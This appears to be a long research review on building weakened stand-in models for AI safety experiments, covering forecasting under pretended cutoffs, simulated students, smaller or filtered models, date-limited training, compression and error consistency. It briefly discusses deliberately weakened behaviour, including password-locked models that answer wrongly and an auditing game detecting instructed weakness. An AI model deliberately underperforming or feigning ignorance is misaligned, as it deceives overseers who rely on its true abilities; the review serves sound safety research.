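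One example shows why the texts are hard to judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. It reasoned that such ceasefires are rare, proposed 10–20% as a rough anchor, and then forecast 4%. There was no ceasefire. Nothing in the reasoning breaks the rule, and a careful person might also have said 4%. The leak becomes visible only when many such forecasts are more accurate than would be expected without knowledge of the outcomes.

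Li and colleagues think that training reasoning models to give correct answers teaches them to build a plausible argument for an outcome they remember. This explanation is a guess based on three models.

### Were the later events just harder to forecast?

Li and colleagues checked whether the later questions were harder by looking at the forecasts that people on Metaculus made in the first two weeks after each question opened. People scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one. That difference of 0.011 is far smaller than even the gap that remained under the instruction.

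Another comparison used questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024, after GPT-5.1's September cutoff but before the January 2025 cutoff that the comparison gives for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek scored 0.136, where lower is better. On events that neither model could have read about, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so its lead on the late-2024 questions wasn't simply due to better forecasting. Each model's scores also worsened abruptly at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek, even with the instruction in place.

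Some gap could also appear without any leak, because distant events are usually harder to forecast. A model that obeyed the instruction perfectly would forecast from the start of 2023, at most about 15 months ahead for the earlier group and at least two years ahead for the later one. The human forecasts can't exclude this explanation, because people forecast each question soon after it opened and so didn't face the same difference.

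The comparison of GPT-5.1 with DeepSeek addresses this problem because both models faced the same questions at the same distance. So the leak is real, but the average gap of 0.07 may overstate it somewhat. Li and colleagues recommend testing forecasters only on events after every model's cutoff, and that advice holds whatever the size of the leak.

### Facts, word meanings and consequences

Researchers have also tested whether a model can give the answer that would have been right at an earlier date. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, wrote prompts that set an artificial cutoff and tried them on three kinds of question:

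- 675 questions about facts that changed, such as who the US president is.
- 303 questions about words that gained a new meaning. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock.
- 689 questions about consequences of a later event. With a cutoff in 2018, a model should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because nobody yet knew about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

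When prompted to forget something, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o succeeded on about 82.5% of the facts, 70.0% of the word meanings and 19.2% of the consequences. The prompts worked when the question named the thing to forget, but the models mostly gave the modern answer when the question depended on that thing without naming it.

The figure for word meanings is less impressive than it looks. Gao and colleagues counted the instruction as a success if it moved the model's definition even slightly closer to the old meaning, so an instruction that shifted definitions at random would succeed about half the time.

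Reasoning models did much better on consequences, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding on about 71% and OpenAI's o3 on about 51%. This seems to conflict with the forecasting study, where reasoning models leaked more. One likely reason is that a model can deduce the answer to the Olympics question, since the Games take place every four years and the next ones after 2016 should be in 2020. A forecasting question under a pretended cutoff requires an honest probability, and the model can't deduce how unsure it would have been.

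Better prompts help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their cutoff in one short sentence before answering, and in some versions also recall relevant facts with their dates. On the questions about consequences, the two steps together raised the share of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4% for GPT-4o and from 39.0% to 58.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4o's share to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that open-ended reasoning leads a model to recall what actually happened.

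They also asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The model knew the date of every event. It correctly denied the event 72.0% of the time with the basic instruction, and 89.5% of the time when both extra steps were added. The extra steps helped a lot, but the model still acknowledged about one in ten events it should not have known about, which makes it a poor stand-in for a model that has never heard of them.

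Success rates also vary a lot with the set-up. Under the same basic instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14.4% of the questions about consequences in the first study and 56.7% in the second. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference. Neither study included a model that had never seen the events, so the results don't show whether an instructed model behaves like one.

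### Pupils with the right score

Education researchers want to test exam questions and tutoring software on simulated pupils. Their experiments are useful here because we can compare these stand-ins with records of real pupils' answers.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, used 489 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing programme. The questions cover grades 4, 8 and 12, and the programme publishes what share of pupils chose each option. Srivatsa and colleagues put 11 models on the same scale as the pupils with the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

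*P*(right) = *e*<sup>θ − *b*</sup> / (1 + *e*<sup>θ − *b*</sup>)

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, estimated as log((1 − *p*) / *p*), where *p* is the share of pupils who answered it correctly. If 70% did so, *b* is about −0.85, and an average pupil, whose θ is 0, has a 70% chance of answering correctly. The researchers then converted each model's θ into a percentile. A perfect stand-in for the average pupil would be at the 50th percentile.

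They tried several prompts. The simplest began "You are an average grade 4 student", with the grade changed as needed. The most detailed told the model to consider whether such a student would get the question right and, if not, to give the wrong answer the student would most likely pick. The results varied enormously:

| Model | Questions | Percentile without a grade prompt | Percentile with one |
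|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Grade 8 mathematics | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Grade 4 mathematics | 89.0 | 44.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Grade 8 mathematics | 70.8 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grade 4 reading | 98.2 | 5.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Grade 12 reading | 83.9 | 55.5 |

On average, the models missed the 50th percentile by 25 to 42 points without a grade prompt and by 15 to 31 points with one, depending on the subject and grade. No combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil across both subjects and all three grades. Two models trained for teaching did no better than the rest.

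So these prompts don't reliably produce even score agreement. A researcher could try prompts until one gave the right score for grade 4 mathematics, but the same model may still be far off for grade 8, as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Srivatsa and colleagues compared only scores, so they did not test error agreement.

More elaborate prompts can control scores quite precisely. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein, 2026) gave Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o a list of skills that a pupil had and lacked, then asked 100 mathematics questions for each of two grades. It tested all 24 combinations of skills. Instructions alone and examples alone both worked badly, but when the prompt contained both, the typical difference between the requested and actual accuracy on a skill (the root mean squared error) fell from about 0.5 to 0.08 in grade 4 and 0.12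 in grade 5. In one profile, Claude was meant to keep two skills and lose two. It scored 85% and 79% on the first two and far worse on the others.

This is the best evidence that an instruction can weaken a model selectively. But the researchers aimed for 0% on missing skills, while guessing would score about 25%. Claude scored 0% on grade 4 fractions, so it must have used its knowledge to avoid the right options, like the password-locked model that always answered wrongly. GPT-4o's 38% on the same skill happens to be closer to the guessing rate, but the researchers' measure counts it as the worse result. They had no data from real pupils, so their study is about controlling what the models get wrong and can't settle whether the simulated pupils are realistic.

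### Pupils with the right mistakes

A harder test for a model is to produce a particular pupil's mistake. *Learning to Make Mistakes* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) gives the example of finding the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10. The correct answer is 27, the largest number minus the smallest, but a pupil who believes that the range is just the largest number will answer 17.

Ross and Andreas used 1,857 school mathematics questions from the education company Eedi. Experts had written the wrong options and described the misconception behind many of them. Ross and Andreas gave models a question and a misconception and asked which option a pupil with that misconception would choose. GPT-4.1 solved 92.4% of the questions correctly but picked the option that matched the misconception only 66.3% of the time. The figures were 85.0% and 64.1% for GPT-4o, and 69.4% and 40.8% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.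 Guessing would give 25%.

Imitating a pupil with a specified misconception is easier than following a grade-level prompt, because the model is given the false rule and only has to apply it consistently. When GPT-4.1 had to invent wrong answers by itself, only 44.7% of them matched a wrong answer that an expert had written for the question.

Ross and Andreas also developed a training method called MISTAKE. A model makes up a wrong answer, guesses the misconception behind it, and simulates a pupil with that misconception. If the simulated pupil arrives at the same wrong answer, the example gets extra weight in training. This raised Llama's accuracy at simulating pupils slightly, from 40.8% to 44.4%. The training examples came from the model and the test answers from experts, so we can't infer from this result what training on real pupils' errors would do.

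Programming offers a much larger record of real mistakes. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, used more than 74,000 distinct faulty programs that undergraduates had written for 37 exercises. They asked five models to write programs that would run but contain exactly one plausible logical error. They then counted the edits needed to turn each simulated program's structure into that of the most similar real one.

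Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok Code Fast 1 came closest to real student programs, at about 16 edits away with their best prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 57 to 87 edits depending on the prompt, and GPT-5 needed 81 to 101, so a model that programs well isn't necessarily good at imitating beginners. The match was also worse on exercises where students had struggled more. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that these distances are hard to interpret. The measure is also lenient, since a simulated error counts as realistic if it resembles any of about 2,000 real programs, even if only one student made that mistake.

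Two of the researchers then judged 401 programs without knowing where each came from. They took 83.7% of Claude's programs for students' work, but they may have answered "student" most of the time, since the paper doesn't report how often they said this of the real student programs. They also rated Claude's errors as more plausible than the real ones, at 4.27 against 3.78 out of 5. In the auditing game, by contrast, investigators found it easier to spot weakness that came from instructions than weakness copied from a real weak model.

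The types of error explain this odd result. Faulty conditions (such as a wrong test in an "if" statement) made up 46.4% of Claude's errors but 24.9% of the students'. In 28.3% of the students' programs, the fault fitted none of the named types, often because several things had gone wrong at once or the whole approach was mistaken, compared with 7.1% of Claude's programs. Keramati and colleagues describe the model as an "idealized novice", one who makes textbook mistakes one at a time. Some of this pattern comes from their prompt, which asked for exactly one error.

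This matters for safety experiments because isolated errors are probably easier to catch or correct. If a simulated novice checking an AI system's code misunderstands only one thing at a time, a scheme for helping it may look more effective than it would be with a real novice who is confused about several things at once.

### Does training on pupils' real work help?

The best evidence comes from *SWIM* (Do, Kontak and Sachan, 2026), which used nearly 13,000 essays by pupils in grades 7 to 10 that human raters had scored on qualities such as content, organisation and spelling. *SWIM* gave a model an essay topic and target scores, and asked for an essay that deserved those scores. An automatic scorer then graded the essay. It measured agreement between target and actual scores on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

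Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.577 and GPT-5.4 reached 0.422 with the best prompts, which included five real essays along with either the scoring rules or contrasts between strong and weak writers. Prompts controlled what the essay said better than how well it was written. The small model Qwen2.5-7B reached only 0.153 with prompts, but training it on real essays and their scores raised this to 0.501 on the same test. Do and colleagues then added reinforcement learning that rewarded essays for matching the target scores, which raised the result to 0.618 on average, ahead of Claude. The improvement also appeared with a different scorer that was not used in training.

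So training on real work does a lot for score agreement. The errors themselves are another matter. Do and colleagues compared essays that were meant to get low scores with real low-scoring essays:

| Feature | Real pupils | Claude with a prompt | Qwen trained on real essays | The same, then rewarded for matching scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors per 100 words | 1.04 | 1.15 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
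| Spelling errors per 100 words | 4.22 | 6.31 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Capital-letter errors per 100 words | 0.65 | 12.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Clauses per sentence | 3.15 | 1.52 | 3.51 | 3.45 |

Claude made capitalization errors at about 19 times the real rate and wrote short, simple sentences, whereas weak writers produce long, rambling ones. The trained model got the sentences about right but made far too few errors. Rewarding it for matching scores improved score agreement more than any other training did, but it also removed the model's last grammar errors, which made agreement on those errors worse.

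Larger models trained on more essays might do better, since Do and colleagues trained only two small ones. For strong writers, the model trained on real essays came within 5% of the real rate of grammar errors. But it matched weak writers poorly, and a weakened model usually has to represent someone who is bad at the task.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PS²*, avoided instructions altogether. At each step, a language model gives every possible next piece of text a numerical score. Liu and colleagues blended the scores of a stronger model with those of a weaker one that they had trained on artificial mistakes:

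*z* = (1 − *p*) *z*<sub>weak</sub> + *p* *z*<sub>strong</sub>

Raising *p* from 0 to 1 moves the simulated pupil gradually from weak to strong. Prompts controlled the pupil's ability much less reliably. When Liu and colleagues described several levels of ability in words, pupils described as weaker sometimes outscored those described as stronger, and with one kind of prompt, the pupil described as weakest had the highest score.

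They also used the simulated pupils to predict which questions real pupils find hard, and compared the predictions with 443,433 answers from 5,533 pupils on Eedi. When the stronger model had 3 billion parameters, the correlation with real difficulty was only 0.44 for blending and 0.38 for the best prompts. Training the weak model on artificial mistakes moved its written answers closer to real pupils' answers on two measures and further away on a third.

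### How well people pretend not to know

It may be unfair to expect a model to pretend perfectly, since people find it difficult too. *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation* (Mazor, Firestone and Phillips, 2026) tested 1,001 adults on two guessing games. Half played Battleship, searching a grid for hidden ships, and half played Hangman, guessing a word letter by letter. Everyone played five ordinary games and five in which they could see the solution throughout but had to play as if they couldn't. They could earn a bonus for pretending convincingly.

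Players were surprisingly good at pretending not to know the answer. They needed about 16 guesses to finish a game of Battleship, almost the same number as in ordinary games. In Hangman they averaged 2.8 wrong guesses, compared with 1.9 in ordinary games, but they made more of them on the words that really were harder, with a correlation of 0.97. Their wrong guesses were sensible for someone who didn't know the answer. They also reproduced the timing of real play, slowing down after a successful guess and taking longest when a real player would have been moderately uncertain.

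The pretenders failed in subtler ways. Their games were too similar. In Battleship, the number of misses had a standard deviation of 1.6, compared with 2.6 in ordinary play, because pretenders avoided very lucky and very unlucky games. They also exaggerated the difference in speed between hits and misses, making it almost three times as large as it should have been. Their guesses made somewhat less use of the information the game had already revealed.

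One test shows how knowing an answer interferes with pretending not to know it. Players saw a half-finished Hangman game in which the word was a fruit, spelled _A_A_A. Of those who didn't know the answer, 90% guessed B or N, evidently thinking of "banana". Among the pretenders, 78% of those told that the word was "banana" guessed B or N, but only 29% of those told that it was "papaya" did. Many in the "papaya" group avoided P because they realised that an ignorant player wouldn't think of "papaya", but it didn't occur to them that such a player would think of "banana".

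Mazor and colleagues think people feign ignorance by consulting a simplified picture of how they would play without that knowledge. They argue that people aren't blocking out what they know, because knowledge leaking through would make pretend games more varied than real ones, and they were less varied. A simplified picture would explain why pretend games get the broad features right but not the variety or the finer details. It also fits the simulated Java programmers, who made typical errors but too few strange ones.

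When other participants watched replays and tried to tell real games from pretend ones, they were right 51% of the time, no better than chance. A simple statistical classifier given three facts about each player's games was right 72% of the time for Battleship and 60% for Hangman. Similarly, the forecasting models' reasoning looked convincing when read, but their average scores showed that they were pretending. Researchers checking whether an instructed model is a good stand-in should therefore compare many of its answers with the target's, because reading a few carefully is likely to be too reassuring.

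## Smaller models, shorter training and less data

Researchers can keep a model from acquiring an ability by giving it fewer parameters, stopping its training early or training it on less text. All three methods avoid the main problem with locked and instructed models, which is that they still have the ability. But the three methods may produce different weak models. For example, a small model, an early checkpoint of a large one and a large model trained on little text could all serve as a supervisor that gets 60% of a task right. If they behave differently in the experiment, the result will depend on which one the researchers used, and that may just be the one that was easiest to get.

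### The case for matching models by loss

The strongest argument that the three methods are interchangeable is that a model's behaviour depends almost entirely on its loss. On this view, two models that predict unseen text equally well will do equally well at other tasks, regardless of their size or how long they trained.

The argument goes back to *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022), which compared six sizes of OPT, a family of language models from Meta, at many checkpoints during training. The models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

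They tested the checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, with two worked examples before each question. Small and large models with the same perplexity had about the same average accuracy. Size and computation predicted accuracy less well. Among models trained with equal computation, smaller ones beat larger ones, except for the very smallest, while among models trained on equal amounts of text, larger ones did better.

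Xia and colleagues also tracked predictions of individual tokens, separating those that had settled, those still improving and those getting worse. Predictions that settled early in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, mostly of function words and punctuation, also settled in the larger models. Predictions that got worse in that model also got worse in the larger ones, but then improved. The three categories cover only about 60% of tokens, but the results suggest that a large model passes through much the same states as a small one before moving on to others. If so, an early checkpoint of a large model would be a good stand-in for a small finished model.

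One of those states matters a lot for safety experiments. To find text that a small model considers likelier than a large one does, Xia and colleagues generated each token from the difference between two models' probabilities, dropping negative values:

*p* ∝ max(0, *p*<sub>small</sub> − *p*<sub>large</sub>)

The texts were grammatical but made little sense. In one, the narrator wakes her husband and finds that she is still asleep. Early in training, models of every size got better at predicting such text. The larger models later gave it lower probability, but the smallest did not. A small model used as a judge may therefore accept fluent falsehoods too readily. Perplexity also predicted behaviour less reliably on these texts, and the researchers concluded that models with equal perplexity are not entirely identical.

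The main comparisons all used one model family, one dataset, similar training procedures and multiple-choice tasks. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the idea more broadly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on a mixture of English and Chinese text. Their 12 tests covered trivia, reading, common sense, exams and mathematics, and some required written answers.

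Again, models of different sizes fell on the same curves. On trivia questions, the rank correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.996, where −1 means that lower loss always went with higher accuracy. On two exams and two sets of mathematics problems, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then accuracy began to rise. A researcher who needs a stand-in that can do some mathematics should therefore check its loss, because size alone won't show whether it has passed this point.

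The newest evidence mostly supports the claim. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes that were trained using different methods of stretching a limited supply of text. All the runs fell on a single curve relating loss to average performance on other tasks.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for using perplexity to compare models from different developers (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Du and colleagues had warned that losses from different training sets aren't directly comparable, partly because models divide text into tokens differently. One remedy is to score every model on the same text and divide the total loss by the text's length in bytes:

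bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

A total loss of 69.3 nats on a 100-byte passage is one bit per byte, however the model splits the passage into tokens. OpenAI scored 13 of its models on a fixed test set of unseen text from its own codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Those scores can be used to compare how well the models predict code, but two models with the same score could still differ on history or law.

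### What equal loss leaves out

The main weakness of the claim is that loss is an average. A model's probability of giving a particular answer is

*P*(answer) = *e*<sup>−ℓ</sup>

where ℓ is its loss on that answer. Suppose one model has a loss of 1 on a fact about chemistry and 3 on a fact about history, while another has a loss of 2 on both. Their averages are equal. But the first gives the chemistry answer a probability of 37% and the history answer 5%, and the second gives each about 14%.

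So equal loss predicts equal behaviour only if the two models' losses fall on roughly the same parts of the text. This seems to be true of models that learn from the same text in the same way, but it is less reliable when the design changes. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared a wide model with 64 layers and a narrow one with 256, trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on other tasks.

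Du and colleagues found that, at equal loss, models of different sizes did about as well as each other on both trivia and mathematics. These results don't support the expectation that a small model would lack facts, which require capacity to store, while a large model's early checkpoint would lack reasoning, which requires longer training.

Changing the training text separates knowledge from skill more clearly. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" trained on web text with the same architecture and amount of computation. Talkie was similar to its twin at language understanding and numeracy but knew less. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 only halved the overall gap. The models were trained with equal computation but not necessarily to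 equal loss, so the comparison doesn't directly contradict the claim about models with equal loss. Still, if the two were matched on numeracy, they would be very different stand-ins for a person answering factual questions.

Two models can also differ by chance. Training normally begins with random weights, and the random seed determines those weights and often the order of the data. Researchers would need to repeat the training with several seeds to tell whether a difference between a small model and an early checkpoint is real. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on a single task varies considerably from one checkpoint to the next, particularly in small models. This variation occurs within training runs, so it doesn't show how much seeds matter, but it is a good reason not to choose a stand-in by its score on one task at one checkpoint. Averages over several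 tasks, or bits per byte on the right answers, give smoother results.

### Early checkpoints and further training

Stopping a training run early differs slightly from planning a short one. Developers usually make large adjustments to the weights at first and smaller ones towards the end. A short planned run goes through this whole schedule, whereas an early checkpoint comes from the middle of a longer one, when the adjustments are still fairly large. Du and colleagues found that both followed the same general trend, but intermediate checkpoints varied more around it. Checkpoints are convenient because they often already exist, and a researcher can pick one close to the strength needed. A short completed run takes extra compute but gives a more predictable model.

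A larger problem appears when the experiment trains the stand-in further, because pretraining loss may not predict which model will do better afterwards. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared copies of a one-billion-parameter model that differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero. The lowest setting gave a pretraining loss of 2.609. Two higher settings gave worse losses of 2.621 and 2.706, but both of those models did noticeably better than the first after fine-tuning.

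Du and colleagues cite earlier work by Tay and colleagues showing that models with equal pretraining loss but different architectures can perform differently after fine-tuning. Du and colleagues note that their own claim is about models answering prompts without fine-tuning. This limits its use in weak-to-strong experiments, where the small supervisor is usually fine-tuned on the task before it labels anything. Two possible supervisors with equal pretraining loss may not be equally good after fine-tuning.

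A large model's early checkpoint would probably gain more from the same fine-tuning than a small, fully trained model with equal loss. The large model has more parameters to adjust and, as Xia and colleagues note of large models with little training, more room to improve. There seems to be no published work that compares the two directly at equal loss.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

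Filtering the training data brings a model closer to true ignorance than any other method of weakening it, because there is no old knowledge for later training to uncover.

*Deep Ignorance* filtered training data to keep models from learning biology facts related to biological weapons, and measured that knowledge with harmless questions. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For the strict filter, a language model listed key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, and the researchers removed every training document containing at least two of them. This removed 8.4% of the main training set and 9.4% of a smaller set used at the end. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents in the smaller set and removed 5.0% of it. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model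 trained for equally long.

The knowledge missing from the models was surprisingly hard to measure, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right on the standard four-option test. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test that presented each answer separately and scored it by the probability the model assigned to it.

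On the second test, the filtered models scored at chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but slightly better than models whose knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training. They may have done so by guessing from the wording of the options, which doesn't require knowledge of the subject. The filtered models showed no general loss of ability on tests of common sense, reading and other exam subjects.

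The filtered models also stayed ignorant after training on unrelated Wikipedia text, which quickly undid the suppression in the other models. They showed substantial resistance to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens about the removed subject. Any knowledge they gained from that text would be new learning, as it would be for a person who had never studied the subject.

But the filtered models could still use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers, and the models did well when each paper's abstract was in the prompt. In a debate experiment, the debaters' arguments could therefore supply much of the missing knowledge. Human judges learn from arguments too, so this is a flaw in the stand-in only if the model learns much faster or more completely than a person would.

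Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic or harmful text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while general tendencies can arise without any particular document. Filtering could produce a judge model without knowledge of virology, but it would be a doubtful way to make one less gullible or biased.

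Adding false information to the training data didn't make the filtered models more ignorant. The researchers had a language model write false versions of the roughly 24,000 documents behind their list of terms, and mixed these into the final stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology, even when false, helped the models guess. Leaving material out was simpler and more effective than adding false material.

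### Models that stop at a date

Training only on text from before a cutoff date removes a much wider range of knowledge than the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which needed a list of terms. To get a model with no knowledge of an event, a researcher can, in principle, leave out everything written since it happened. This would give forecasting experiments the true ignorance that an instruction in the prompt failed to produce.

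For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, almost all of it from books in Harvard's library. They then tested several such models on historical events. In the table, the lower figure in each range counts an answer only if it gives the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The higher figure doesn't require the right year.

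| Model | Last year of training text | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, best chat version | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0.0–0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0–0.5% | 0.0% |

The leaks look tiny and compare well with those of the prompted Llama model in the previous section, which acknowledged about one in ten events that it should have denied, but the tests were different. We also have to read the last column alongside the one before it. TimeCapsuleLLM recalled no later events, but it also recalled almost no earlier ones, so its result is weak evidence that its training data was clean. Talkie gives better evidence because it recalled up to half of the earlier events but fewer than 1% of the later ones.

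Luo and colleagues also measured how many bits per byte each model needed to predict descriptions of events. The old-text models needed more bits for later events, with the rise starting shortly before their cutoffs, while a modern Llama model showed no such rise. The modern model is an important control because descriptions of later events might be harder to predict for any model. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a Classical Chinese model, makes the same point about controls and notes that fine-tuning a modern model on old text doesn't give it a real cutoff, because the effects of its modern training remain.

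The remaining leaks have mundane causes. Library records often date a journal by the year of its first volume, so much later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 can enter the training text. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to this mistake. Modern introductions and footnotes in old books also cause leaks. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although they had filtered its training text for anachronisms.

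More knowledge can leak in when researchers turn the model into a chat assistant. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues instead took their example answers from old documents, allowing only words from the source passage and a short list of common function words. This should keep out many modern facts and phrases, though modern models still helped write and select the questions.

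A date limit can also weaken a model in ways unrelated to the date. Old books have to go through text-recognition software, which makes many mistakes. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the raw output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Some of talkie's weakness therefore comes from text-recognition errors, which would not have affected a person in 1930.

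The tests can also be unfair to models trained on old text. Luo and colleagues took questions about everyday activities such as cooking and rewrote them in older prose. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of the modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A researcher who used modern questions to match an old-text model to a target would be matching them partly on familiarity with modern English.

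As with filtered biology, the prompt can supply some of the knowledge missing from the training data. Levine and colleagues gave old-text models a few example programs in Python, a programming language that appeared sixty years after their cutoff. With 100 attempts at each new problem, the models solved a small share. The correct programs were all single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, the model reversed a function that shifts letters forward by changing a plus sign to a minus. The model was really ignorant of computers, but it could still learn a little about them within one prompt.

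Models with more recent cutoffs would be more useful for forecasting. Luo and colleagues cite finance researchers who have trained families of models with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024. The largest model has only 4 billion parameters. Such models are a good way to measure how much hindsight helps, but they are probably too weak to show how well the best current forecasters would do without knowing the outcome.

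### Do compressed models fail like small ones?

Compression makes a finished model's weights less precise (quantisation) or removes some of its parts (pruning). It takes little compute, and researchers can increase it gradually. However, its effect depends on the size of the original model, which can make it a less convenient way to turn a large model into a smaller one.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied this with unfinished sentences, such as one in which Mary and John visit a shop and John hands a drink to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary". Some attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier in the text, raise the score for "Mary", while others lower it. Gupta and colleagues switched off some of the heads that raise it and measured how much of the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John"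 disappeared.

The final loss was often smaller than the damage, because the rest of the model partly compensated. They wrote this as

*H* = *D* − *R* − *B* − *N*

where *H* is the harm to the final answer and *D* is the contribution of the damaged heads that was lost. *R* is the gain when the heads that lower Mary's score ease off, *B* is the extra help from other components, and *N* is a correction for the way the model rescales its activity at the end.

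Six Pythia models received damage of the same size, *D* = 0.5. In the model with 410 million parameters, the three forms of compensation added up to about 0.55, so Mary's lead rose slightly. In the model with 12 billion parameters, they added up to only about 0.12, so Mary's lead fell by 0.38. One reason is that the smaller model normally lowers Mary's score by 1.1 points, compared with 0.2 in the larger one, so it can compensate more by reducing that suppression.

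Compensation also weakened as models got larger when Gupta and colleagues stored the helpful heads' weights in 4 bits or pruned half of the eligible heads. A compression setting that barely affects a small model could therefore weaken a large one considerably, so researchers should measure the compressed model's abilities each time. The result may not apply to every large model or task, because the experiment tested one simple retrieval task and the quantisation targeted the heads that perform it, whereas ordinary compression usually affects the whole model.

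Indirect evidence suggests that a compressed large model probably doesn't make the same mistakes as a small one. A direct comparison is still needed, because Gupta and colleagues compared the amount of damage that reached the answer rather than the mistakes themselves. Other studies they cite found that compression particularly harms performance on rare examples, factual knowledge, long texts and less common languages. One found that a compressed model can keep nearly the same accuracy while many of its answers switch between right and wrong. Another found that failures on knowledge-heavy tasks may not show up in perplexity, so matching a compressed model to a small one by loss is especially risky.

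The Pythia models also reached the answer in different ways. In the four smaller ones, Mary's lead rose above its final value partway through the model and then fell, while in the two largest it kept growing until the end. Damaging a large model's retrieval heads reduces this lead, but there is no obvious reason why it would make the model work like a small one.

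## Whether equal scores mean equal mistakes

Researchers can often match a weakened model's score to its target's by choosing the right size, checkpoint or prompt, but the two may still make different mistakes. OpenAI's "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested its own stand-in and found that this difference can change the result of an experiment.

### Counting shared mistakes

Suppose two agents each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they will agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 90%, the formula for error consistency gives

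*k* = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 / 0.32 ≈ 0.69

Each agent gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and 15 of these are the same questions. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 4. The agents' agreement beyond chance is therefore about 0.69 of the possible maximum.

With only a hundred questions, though, sampling error could easily put the observed agreement anywhere from 84% to 96%, and *k* anywhere from 0.50 to 0.88.

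The measure comes from *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared image classifiers with people. A value of 0.69 would be high for such a comparison. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of image recognition, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and vision models.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that error consistency can't be high if two models' accuracies are very different. Suppose a weak model gets 60% of questions right, a strong one gets 90% right, and the weak model fails on every question that the strong one fails on. Their errors overlap as much as possible, but they agree on only 70% of questions. Chance agreement would be 58%, so their error consistency, *k*, is 0.29. A low value for a weak and a strong model is therefore poor evidence that they fail in different ways. The measure works better for a stand-in and a target with equal scores, which is the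 comparison we need here.

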